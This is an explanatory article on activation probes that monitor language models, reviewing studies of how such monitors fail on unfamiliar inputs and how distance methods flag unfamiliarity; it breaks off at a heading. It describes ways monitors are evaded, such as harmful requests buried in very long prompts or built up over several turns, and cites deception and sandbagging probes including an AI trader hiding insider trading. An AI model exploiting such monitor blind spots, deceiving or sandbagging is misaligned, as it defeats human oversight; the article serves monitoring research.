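# Uncertainty-Aware Activation Monitors and the Detection of Unfamiliar Inputs

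## What is an activation monitor, and what would it have to know about its own limits?

An activation monitor is a small classifier that runs alongside a deployed AI model and takes the model's internal activations as input. It raises an alarm when something appears to be wrong, such as when a user wants help with a cyberattack or a conversation turns to a topic where bad advice could do serious harm. Developers train a monitor on a limited set of labelled examples and then run it on live traffic, some of which looks nothing like those examples. An ordinary monitor still returns a score for every input, but it has no output that indicates whether its score on an unfamiliar input can be trusted.

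### Activations and the linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for every token, called an activation, which has thousands of entries in a large model. Many properties of a text correspond roughly to directions in the space of these vectors, so a classifier as simple as a weighted sum of the entries can often detect them.

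A probe is a small classifier that developers train on activations while leaving the network itself unchanged. The linear probe is the simplest kind:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w is a vector of learned weights of the same length, and b is a single learned number. The product w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the sigmoid function σ maps w·h + b to a number between 0 and 1. The output p is the verdict score, the probe's estimate that the target property is present. Training adjusts w and b to bring p close to 1 on positive examples and close to 0 on negative ones. The operator picks a threshold and acts whenever p exceeds it.

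A text has many tokens, so a probe also needs a rule for combining them. The basic linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) averages w·h over all tokens. Other designs take the maximum, or learn which tokens to weight most heavily (an attention probe). McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared six such rules in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, using activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight language model. Attention probes did best by a small margin, and probes that used only the last token did consistently badly. Another language model wrote the training texts. In one high-stakes example, the writer protests about negligence at a construction site that endangers everyone there. In a low-stakes one, an equally exasperated writer begs the group to decide where to have dinner.

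Operators like probes mainly because they need little extra computation. Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every conversation with a second language model of similar capability could double the cost of the service, whereas a probe reuses activations that the first model already computes. McKenzie and colleagues' probes matched the performance of medium-sized language-model monitors with about a millionth of the computation. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports that copying the activations out adds no measurable delay for single requests and 0.067% for batches of eight. Google now runs probes on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

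Probes can also need little training data, depending on the concept. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 barely hurt probes for high-stakes situations and harmful replies, but made probes that check whether an assistant followed its instructions much worse.

There is weaker evidence for another argument for probes, that activations reveal something the transcript does not. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) compares monitors that receive the activations behind a given behaviour with monitors that receive activations from other runs of the same model, matched on what an observer could see in the transcript. The monitors with substituted activations kept most of the performance, and using the original activations gave a modest but consistent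 improvement.

### Confidence far from the training data

Suppose activations had only two entries. The harmful training examples cluster around (2, 0), the harmless ones around (−2, 0), and training gives w = (1.5, 0) and b = 0. The decision boundary, where p = 0.5, is then the vertical axis. At the centre of the harmful cluster, the probe outputs σ(3), or 0.95. An input at (6, 0), well outside both clusters, gets σ(9), or 0.9999, so the probe is more confident there than on a typical harmful training example. An input at (2, 40) is even further from both clusters but gets 0.95, the same score as a typical harmful example, because the second entry of w is 0 and the input's second entry therefore has no effect on the output.

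w·h + b equals the length of w times the signed distance from h to the boundary. The probe's confidence (the larger of p and 1 − p) therefore rises with distance from the boundary and depends on nothing else, including distance from the training data. In a space of several thousand dimensions, w is only one direction, so inputs like the one at (2, 40) can lie far from the training data in many directions perpendicular to w without any effect on the probe's confidence.

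A more elaborate probe does not necessarily behave better. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function (plus a constant) within each. As almost any input is scaled up, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. The class scores then grow at different rates, and the confidence in one class tends to 1. Some activation probes contain ReLU layers, so the result applies to them too. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a standard correction for overconfidence, does not solve the problem. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) plots a two-dimensional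 example in which the corrected classifier is still overconfident away from its data.

The theorem concerns inputs that can grow without limit, but a deployed monitor receives only the activations its model produces, so how often it encounters the problem has to be measured. The problem comes from the choice of function, and some classifiers avoid it. Hein and colleagues also prove that a classifier built from radial basis functions, whose output depends on the input's distances to the training points, gives the classes nearly equal probabilities when the input is far enough from every training point.

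### Four questions about one input

The statement that "the system is uncertain about this input" can mean at least four things:

1. The input is unfamiliar to the base model, the language model whose activations the monitor uses.
2. The input is unfamiliar to the monitor, because nothing like it was in the monitor's training set.
3. The monitor's verdict is likely to be wrong.
4. The base model is unsure of its own answer.

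A base model has trained on an enormous range of text, while its monitor has trained on perhaps a few hundred short prompts, so a doctor's dictated notes may be routine for the model and entirely new to the monitor. The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD), meaning not drawn from the distribution behind some training set, is therefore only meaningful if we specify which training set. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) defines it relative to the probe. For a probe that separates dogs from cats, only pictures of dogs and cats count as in-distribution, so a picture of a lorry is out-of-distribution even if the underlying image model has trained on many pictures of lorries.

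How unfamiliar an input is does not reliably predict whether a classifier will get it wrong. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) describes a classifier trained to tell positive from negative film reviews and then tested on Yelp reviews of businesses. A separate detector, which scored how improbable each text was under a language model tuned on the film reviews, told the two sources apart almost perfectly, but the classifier's accuracy rose slightly, from 93.8% to 94.4%. In another pairing, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the detector separated the new texts from the old nearly as well, but accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5%. An operator who saw only the unfamiliarity scores could not have known which change would reduce accuracy.

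Errors also happen on familiar inputs, for example close to the decision boundary. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) therefore treats distance to the training set and distance to the boundary as separate quantities. Practical monitoring systems often use only something like distance to the boundary. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, treat cases as "uncertain" and send them to a larger model for review when their scores lie near the median, so the input at (2, 40) would probably not be sent.

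The base model's uncertainty about its own answer is the easiest of the four to confuse with the monitor's, since researchers study both with the same tools. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) fits Bayesian linear models to a language model's activations, one set for questions the model answered correctly and one for those it got wrong, and uses them to predict whether a new answer is true. This probe accounts for uncertainty, but it targets factual errors in the model's output. A language model may know very well how to pick a lock even if its monitor has never trained on a question about locks.

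An uncertainty-aware monitor has to assess whether its training set covers the input and whether its verdict is likely to be wrong. In the natural design, it outputs a verdict score and a separate unfamiliarity score that should be high when the input is unlike the training data.

### Kinds of unfamiliar input

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, formally defines one distribution as out-of-distribution relative to another if some region of the input space holds nearly all the probability of the first and practically none of the second. Real collections of text seldom separate so cleanly, and researchers mostly use looser categories.

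In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* calls much the same thing "background shift" and gives the example of moving from film reviews to book reviews, where "beautifully" still signals praise but "book" replaces "movie". A semantic shift introduces classes that were absent from training, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers.

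Near-OOD and far-OOD describe how large the change is. For text, *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) reserves "near" for new classes within the same domain, such as a question about an account balance given to a classifier trained on transfer requests. "Far" means a different domain, such as general-knowledge questions given to a sentiment classifier. Other papers use the terms differently. *COOkeD* (2025) defines near-OOD as semantic shift alone and far-OOD as semantic plus covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues sort the test sets for their largest image collection by how hard they are for detectors, so near-OOD is harder by definition.

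These terms fit a monitor a little awkwardly. Its two labels, harmful and harmless, cover every possible input, so strictly speaking no new class can appear, but a new kind of harm can. Suppose a monitor was trained on short English requests about hacking. The same requests in Portuguese, or deep inside a long document, are a covariate shift. Requests for help with forging prescriptions are effectively a semantic shift, because the features that marked hacking requests as harmful don't identify the harm here. A request about card fraud would be near-OOD for this monitor, and a page of chess notation would be far-OOD.

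*COOkeD* follows the convention that a covariate shift should not raise the unfamiliarity score, because a good classifier should be able to handle the shift. This expectation can fail for monitors. For example, Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did not generalize to long ones.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A score of 0.5 can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the case itself, while epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little relevant data and would shrink with more. Wang and colleagues illustrate both with an olive. Only about 60% of people say an olive is a fruit, because the category is fuzzy, and looking at more olives won't settle the question. Someone who is shown an olive in a martini glass and told it is a "blicket" may also be about 60% sure that an olive on a tree is a blicket, but this time because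 they have seen only one example. Wang and colleagues' probe gave a probability of 57% for the fruit question and 91% for the blicket question, but its separate measure of knowledge was far lower for the blicket, so the more extreme probability had weaker evidence behind it.

A monitor's uncertainty about "How do I get into a locked car?" is aleatoric, while its uncertainty about a request in a format absent from training is epistemic. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the line between the two is partly a matter of convention, since it depends on the type of model and the features it receives. For example, if the monitor also received the earlier conversation, in which the user complains of having left the keys on the seat, the question about the car would be much less ambiguous.

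The usual way to put numbers on the two kinds needs several predictors for the same task. Let M predictors give the probabilities p₁ to p_M, with average p̄, and let H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) be the entropy of a yes-or-no prediction in nats, which is 0 at certainty and ln 2 ≈ 0.693 at p = 0.5. Then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + I

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the expected entropy, is the average doubt within each predictor and stands for aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder I is the mutual information between the label and the choice of predictor. It measures how much the true label would reveal about which predictor to believe, and it stands for epistemic uncertainty. Four pairs of predictors show how it behaves:

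| Predictions | Total | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The first two pairs both average 0.5, but the decomposition correctly separates them. It gives about 0.37 nats of epistemic uncertainty when the predictors contradict each other and none when they agree that both outcomes are equally likely. Mutual information measures only disagreement, so, as the last pair shows, the decomposition gives no epistemic uncertainty when both predictors are confidently wrong in the same way, even far from any training data. For a single probe, the epistemic term is zero on every input.

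The third pair illustrates a criticism that Gillis and Trappenberg repeat from earlier work: mutual information is low when predictors lean only weakly in opposite directions. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists several objections, including that mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance. It is 0.19 nats when belief is spread evenly over all probabilities from 0 to 1, but 0.69 nats when the probability is known to be either 0 or 1, with even odds between them. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, go further and question whether total uncertainty should be split into a sum at all. The decomposition is still standard, but its epistemic term is better read as a measure of disagreement than of ignorance.

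### Scoring a detector

Researchers usually report how well a score separates two groups as the AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negative cases that raise an alarm at a given threshold. For a monitor, the positive cases should be the inputs that ought to raise an alarm. These are harmful inputs for the verdict score and inputs that are OOD relative to the monitor's training set for the unfamiliarity score. For the unfamiliarity score, the FPR at 95% detection is the share of familiar inputs flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones.

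Papers differ on which inputs count as positive, even within one project. *OpenOOD* (2022) counts familiar inputs as positive, while its successor by Zhang and colleagues counts unfamiliar ones, as does *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018). *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, counts unfamiliar inputs as positive but sets its threshold so that 95% of the familiar ones pass. Swapping the classes and the sign of the score leaves the AUROC unchanged but can change the FPR a great deal. Suppose unfamiliarity scores are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for familiar inputs, and mean 3 and standard deviation 2 for unfamiliar ones. The AUROC is 0.91 either way. A threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar inputs also flags 61% of the familiar ones, while a threshold that passes 95% of the familiar inputs misses 25% of the unfamiliar ones.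 A paper could report either 61% or 25% as this detector's "FPR@95".

A monitor with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at the low FPRs that operators need. The best attention probe of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On the test data, at an FPR of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, against 55% for the best language-model monitor. When nearly all traffic is harmless, even a 1% FPR produces many false alarms, ten thousand for every million harmless requests. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither their probes nor most of the alternatives could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, though a probe could serve as a first filter before a check that uses more compute.

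## How do activation monitors behave on inputs unlike their training data?

Activation monitors usually do worse on inputs unlike their training data, but the size of the drop varies widely. Some probes that were almost perfect on familiar test prompts missed every harmful prompt in a new collection. Others kept most of their accuracy when the inputs changed from synthetic texts to real conversations.

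### Probes that missed unseen harmful prompts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, using seven language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a support vector machine, which draws the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two classes. Its input was the activation of the prompt's last token at the model's last layer.

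For the familiar test, they mixed one harmful collection with one harmless collection and held back 20% of the prompts. Accuracy was above 98% in every case. For the unfamiliar test, they trained on harmless instructions from a collection called Alpaca and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They then tested the probes on three new collections. Dolly contains only harmless prompts, while HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful ones, so accuracy on these two is simply the share of prompts that the probe caught. The ranges below cover all seven models:

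| Harmful training set | Accuracy on familiar prompts | Dolly prompts correctly passed | HarmBench prompts caught | AdvBench prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

The worst case was a probe on Gemma-3-27B that scored 99.4% on familiar prompts but caught none of the HarmBench prompts. Using larger models did not consistently help.

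The Dolly results suggest that the probe ranked prompts poorly and that its threshold was not the only problem. The same Gemma-3-27B probe flagged 10.2% of Dolly's harmless prompts and none of HarmBench's harmful ones, so every flagged Dolly prompt scored higher than every HarmBench prompt. An operator who lowered the threshold enough to catch even one HarmBench prompt would still have flagged at least a tenth of Dolly. In nine of the fourteen combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench.

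### What the probes had learned

Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned the style of the harmful prompt collections rather than the harm itself. They first trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short word sequences, on the same data. These classifiers reached between 84% and 100% accuracy on familiar prompts, and most exceeded 95%. A monitor could therefore score well on familiar prompts without representing harm, although this doesn't prove that the probes did.

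In the next, more direct experiment, GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rewrote the harmful prompts to remove their harmful content while keeping their grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o then paraphrased a selection of them to change the sentence patterns, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% as harmless.

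The false alarms on the rewritten prompts are strong evidence that sentence patterns matter. The recovery after paraphrasing is weaker evidence, because all the paraphrased prompts were harmless. A probe that labels nearly any unfamiliar prompt harmless would also do well on them, and the HarmBench results suggest that some of these probes did that. Testing the probes on paraphrased harmful prompts would have distinguished between the two explanations.

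Single words could also trigger false alarms. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

Sentence form may also explain why ForbiddenQuestions was the worse training set. It contains questions, whereas many prompts in Alpaca and AdvBench are commands. A probe could separate the two training classes fairly well by distinguishing questions from commands, and it would then classify AdvBench's commands as harmless. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

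Changing the probe made little difference. Probes on the first, middle and last layers of three models caught between 23% and 46% of AdvBench prompts. Logistic regression and a small neural network flagged the rewritten prompts about as often as the support vector machine did. Yet when the researchers asked three of the language models whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each of four collections, including HarmBench and AdvBench. The models could evidently identify harmful prompts, so the probes failed because of what they had extracted from the activations.

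### High-stakes probes that transferred

McKenzie and colleagues got much better results with their high-stakes probes, which they trained on roughly 8,000 texts, all generated by GPT-4o. They tested the probes on six outside collections, which included medical reports, doctor-patient conversations, social media posts about mental health, and conversations in which an assistant uses software tools. Five of the six differ sharply in length from the training texts, which average 99 tokens. The collections' averages range from 23 to 804 tokens. AUROC fell from above 0.99 on synthetic test texts to a mean of about 0.92 on the outside collections.

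This drop is modest. Word counts cannot explain the transfer, because a classifier that used only word statistics did far worse than the probe on the same collections.

The average hides weak results on some collections. The researchers used parts of four collections during development, so only the mental health posts and a set of adversarial prompts were entirely new. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.90 on the adversarial prompts but did worse than almost all the language-model monitors on the mental health posts, where they raised false alarms on short remarks such as "What's the schedule?" They also missed many high-stakes cases in the tool-use collection. A request for a stock price looks routine, but it can be high-stakes if the assistant serves a trading company.

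Like Wang and colleagues' probes, these probes were sensitive to single words. One classified a question about leaving with a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but its classification changed when the researchers deleted "emergency".

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained five high-stakes probes on Llama-3.1-8B, using a subset of the same synthetic data. AUROC was between 0.885 and 0.996 on familiar texts but fell by 0.20 to 0.28 on one of McKenzie and colleagues' outside collections. The best of the five probes reached 0.774 there, compared with about 0.95 for McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe on the 70B model. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size explains the gap, but it probably doesn't explain all of it, because McKenzie and colleagues also trained a probe on the 8B model,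 and its mean AUROC over the six collections was 0.887, only 0.03 below that of the larger model. Bajwa and Poesio also used fewer training examples, stored the model at lower numerical precision and left out the tokens that mark the chat format.

### Why the results differ

The most important difference is probably how the two teams built their training sets. Wang and colleagues took harmful prompts from one collection and harmless prompts from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the label. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write high-stakes and low-stakes texts in pairs, instructing it to make each pair as similar as possible. They varied tone, length, language and format across the pairs, and removed texts dominated by words that gave away the label. This filtering made the label harder to predict from vocabulary, but a classifier using only word counts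 could still label 88.9% of the resulting training data correctly.

How well a probe transfers also depends on the concept it detects. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on other kinds from the same generated data. AUROC was 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for following instructions. On real samples, the figures were lower but in the same order (0.87, 0.75 and 0.59). High-stakes situations seem to look similar across many settings, so probes for McKenzie and colleagues' task transfer comparatively easily. The comparison with Wang and colleagues is loose because they classified harmful requests, not harmful replies.

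The probes also received different activations. McKenzie et al.'s best designs combined activations from all the tokens at a middle layer, while Wang et al. used only the last token, which performed worst in McKenzie et al.'s comparison.

Finally, the two teams used different metrics. McKenzie and colleagues computed AUROC within each outside collection, which is unaffected by a shift that raises or lowers all the scores in a collection equally. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed threshold on collections with only one class, where such a shift can lower accuracy. This difference explains some of the contrast, but the overlap between Dolly and HarmBench scores shows that ranking failed as well. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time on the same data, so how much each contributes is unknown.

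More varied training data helps, but monitors still do worse on unfamiliar data. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites a study in which classifiers for malicious prompts lost 8 to 16 points of AUROC (out of 100) when the researchers held out whole datasets instead of random examples. *Latent Undertow* (2026) applies the same test to 29 datasets, training on 28 and testing on the one left out. One of its probes had a mean AUROC of 0.81 over the seven left-out datasets that contained both classes, but the results varied widely (±0.16). The best probe design also differed between datasets, so an operator could not safely choose a probe by its average score.

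Tests that match harmful and harmless prompts by topic are even harder. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) cites AUROCs of only 0.59 to 0.69 on such pairs.

### Deception probes and the choice of directions

A single deception probe can transfer much better to some inputs than to others. Bajwa and Poesio built training pairs from 306 true facts. In each pair, one system prompt told Llama-3.1-8B to be honest and the other told it to be deceptive, but the assistant's reply began with the same true statement in both. The probes received only activations from this shared text. Three of the five probes separated familiar test cases perfectly, and the lowest AUROC was 0.948.

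Bajwa and Poesio then tested their probes on two new datasets. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on AI Liar, where, as in training, the honest and deceptive replies are identical and only the system prompt differs. In Roleplaying, a character has a motive to lie, and the replies themselves differ. The best probe scored 0.706 on this dataset, while an earlier probe by the safety lab Apollo Research had scored 0.964 on it using the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. Model size is again a plausible reason for the gap, but Bajwa and Poesio did not run their method on the larger model.

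Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested whether the same 8B model's activation space lacks the information needed to detect deception or the probe chooses the wrong direction in that space. They trained on Roleplaying and tested on three other datasets. The AUROC was 0.706 on a dataset where an AI trader conceals insider trading in its report, 0.874 on one where the trader conceals it when asked to confirm what it did, and 0.606 on one about sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

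They next computed the principal components of the Roleplaying activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and kept the first 100. Probes trained on the target datasets using only these components scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, so the components contained the relevant information. They then added components one at a time, keeping those that most improved the score on the target. With only 8 to 15 components, a probe whose weights were learned only from Roleplaying scored about 0.93 on the insider-trading report and 0.83 on sandbagging.

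The search used labels from the target datasets, which an operator facing unfamiliar traffic would not have, so these figures are an upper limit. Simple substitutes for the search did not work. Choosing the components with the most variance gave much worse results on the two harder datasets, and choosing those with the largest weights in the original probe gave about the same results as that probe.

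A language model did better by looking at the training examples at both ends of each component, describing the contrast and rating how well it would generalise. The 19 top-rated components closed 78% of the gap to the upper limit on the insider-trading report, but only 25% on sandbagging. All these results come from one model and one training dataset, so it is unclear how far they extend.

If the result holds more widely, a probe can fail on new inputs because its training data does not determine which of several useful directions it learns. This uncertainty is epistemic, since more varied examples would narrow the choice. A single probe uses only one direction, and its output does not show that others were available.

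### Longer prompts and real users

Deployment brings less exotic shifts, and they can do just as much damage. Kramár and colleagues trained probes for cyberattack requests on prompts of ordinary length and then hid similar requests among whole code repositories, in prompts that could run to about a million tokens. The table gives the share of attacks missed and the share of harmless long prompts flagged for four designs:

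| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention over short windows, highest window counts | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging explains the first row. Suppose a probe averages token scores before applying a sigmoid, and each token of ordinary code scores −3 while each token of a harmful request scores +5. A 50-token request on its own gets σ(5), or 0.99. Adding the same request to 900,000 tokens of code raises the average from −3 to about −2.9996, which gives an output of 0.05. The probe misses the request with the same confidence it would have on an ordinary harmless prompt.

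Training on long prompts solved most of the problem but took 22 times the resources. Scoring short windows of the prompt and using the highest score worked nearly as well, without any long training prompts. This can cause false alarms, because a longer prompt is more likely to contain a harmless passage that scores highly. One design that used the highest token scores missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

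Multi-turn conversations remained difficult for the probes even though the training data included some. The mean-pooled linear probe missed 63% of attacks that built up gradually, and the windowed attention probe missed 26%. Language-model monitors can have similar trouble. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, missed 55% of the long attacks.

A monitor can raise more false alarms when harmless prompts come from a different source. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. The researchers set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from the Dolly dataset, then applied it to prompts from real chatbot users. A linear probe on Llama-2 flagged 19.8% of these users' harmless prompts. Another detector, which compares a prompt's activations with stored harmful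 and harmless examples, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. The linear probe's training data included Dolly prompts, so its threshold had in effect been set on familiar inputs. Setting thresholds on real-user prompts brought false alarms closer to the 5% target, but the detectors then missed many attacks of certain types.

### Did the scores become less confident?

A verdict score is well calibrated if it matches how often the target property is present. For example, 80% of inputs with a score near 0.8 should be positive. AUROC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a monitor can no longer separate two equally common classes but remains calibrated, its scores should move towards 0.5, and an operator could see that something was wrong.

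Most of the studies above did not check whether this happens. Wang et al. report accuracy but not how far the missed prompts lay from the boundary. Bajwa and Poesio report AUROC, as do Yoo and Skapars. Kramár et al. and Tehabsim et al. report error rates at chosen thresholds.

McKenzie and colleagues plotted calibration on their six outside collections. The probes mostly underestimated the stakes, giving scores lower than the actual share of high-stakes cases. Calibration was particularly poor on the doctor–patient conversations, probably because there were only 86 test examples, and on the mental health posts, where the probes also ranked cases badly. The scores on those posts therefore did not properly reflect the loss of accuracy.

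The underestimate could shrink or become an overestimate in deployment if high-stakes cases are rarer there than in the test collections, where they made up half of the cases by design. A smaller share of the cases with a given score would then be high-stakes.

Two studies of probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct offer indirect evidence. Both use expected calibration error or a similar measure, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on a forecasting model had a calibration error of 0.044 on familiar questions, 0.064 on questions from one outside news source, and 0.140 on questions from another.

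Unfamiliar data does not always make probes overconfident, though. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) studies language models that grade other models' answers. On one unseen benchmark, its probes became underconfident and gave high confidence to fewer judgements, although those judgements were more often right. An operator therefore can't correct for unfamiliar data by lowering every score by a fixed amount.

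A more elaborate monitor could describe activations in words and state how sure it is. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four language models trained to describe activations. Each had to name a secret word that another model had learned to conceal, using only that model's activations. The confidence they stated, on a scale from 0 to 100, was nearly useless. The calibration error was between 0.56 and 0.78, and one model wrote "100" almost every time.

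The researchers got better confidence estimates from the same models by giving them a list of 20 candidate words and computing the probability of each. These estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96, and the calibration error fell to between 0.08 and 0.13. The method needs the correct answer to be on the list, which an operator can't guarantee for a new kind of harm. The experiment also did not compare familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones, so it does not show whether the estimates would stay reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

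Activations may give a better warning of unfamiliar inputs than the verdict score does. When Wang and colleagues plotted activations along principal components, the unseen collections formed their own clusters, which a separate unfamiliarity score might detect. But the harmless rewrites that had caused many false alarms lay among the original harmful prompts, so such a score would probably miss them.

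## How do distance and density methods measure unfamiliarity?

Distance methods score a new input by how far its activation lies from those of the training examples. Density methods estimate how probable the activation is under the training distribution and treat improbable ones as unfamiliar. Most of these methods need only the training activations, which the monitor's developer already has, so they can be built without examples of unfamiliar inputs.

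### Mahalanobis distance

The ordinary (Euclidean) distance from the training mean treats all directions alike, although activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance measures each direction in units of the data's own spread. A developer computes it in three steps:

1. Run the n training examples through the base model, record one activation hᵢ for each, and average them to get the mean μ.
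2. Compute the covariance matrix C = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ − μ)(hᵢ − μ)ᵀ. Its diagonal holds the variance of each entry, and the other cells show how pairs of entries vary together.
3. Score a new activation h as D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ)).

Suppose activations have two uncorrelated entries with mean 0 and variances of 100 and 1. Then D = √(x²/100 + y²), and the two distances rank these points in opposite orders:

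| Point | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10 | 1 |
| (0, 5) | 5 | 5 |

The first point is only one standard deviation from the mean, while the second is five standard deviations away.

Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlations between entries. If two entries each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9, the points (2, 2) and (2, −2) have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. The second is larger because the entries normally rise and fall together, and (2, −2) breaks that pattern.

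If the training activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the log density at h is a constant minus D²/2, where D is the Mahalanobis distance. Ranking inputs from smallest to largest distance is then the same as ranking them from highest to lowest density.

### Classes, backgrounds and neighbours

A single Gaussian describes a monitor's training data poorly when harmful and harmless examples form separate clusters. In the earlier example, the harmful cluster is around (2, 0) and the harmless one is around (−2, 0). If each has a variance of 0.25 in both directions, the point (0, 0) is four standard deviations from the center of each cluster. But a Gaussian fitted to all the data has its mean at (0, 0), so it gives that point a distance of 0.

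The class-conditional version computes a mean for each class and usually a shared covariance of the deviations from those means. The score is the distance to the nearer class mean. The point at (0, 0) scores 4, and the input at (2, 40), which the linear probe could not distinguish from a typical harmful example, scores 80. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses this design for a safety classifier, with one mean for safe prompts and one for unsafe prompts.

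Some developers fit a Gaussian to safe examples only, as Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) do in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. A large distance from that Gaussian can then mean either a new kind of input or a familiar kind of harm. This is acceptable if both should raise an alarm, but the score no longer measures unfamiliarity alone.

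Relative Mahalanobis distance takes an input's squared distance from the training data and subtracts its squared distance from a background Gaussian that describes broader data. Suppose the training data have variance 1 in both directions, while general text has variance 25 in the first and 1 in the second, with all means at zero. The points (5, 0) and (0, 5) both have a squared distance of 25 from the training data. Their squared distances from the background are 1 and 25, so their relative scores are 24 and 0. The relative score detects the first point, which is ordinary text missing from the monitor's training set, but misses the second, which is equally far from the training data and the background. An operator who also wants to catch inputs like the second would need the plain distance.

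Nearest-neighbour methods make no assumption about the shape of the data. They store the training activations and score a new one by its distance to the k-th closest, where k is a small number that the developer chooses. This works for any number of clusters, but the method must search the stored activations for every input. The activations also need sensible scaling, because Euclidean distance treats all directions alike. Many implementations first scale every vector to length 1, so that only its direction affects the distance.

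Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours each work better in some cases. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested both on a model that summarises BBC articles, using CNN articles, other news, Reddit posts and chat dialogues as unfamiliar data. Mahalanobis distance had the higher mean AUROC on activations from the input text (0.88 against 0.80), while nearest neighbours did slightly better on activations from the generated summaries (0.88 against 0.86).

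### Which activations to measure

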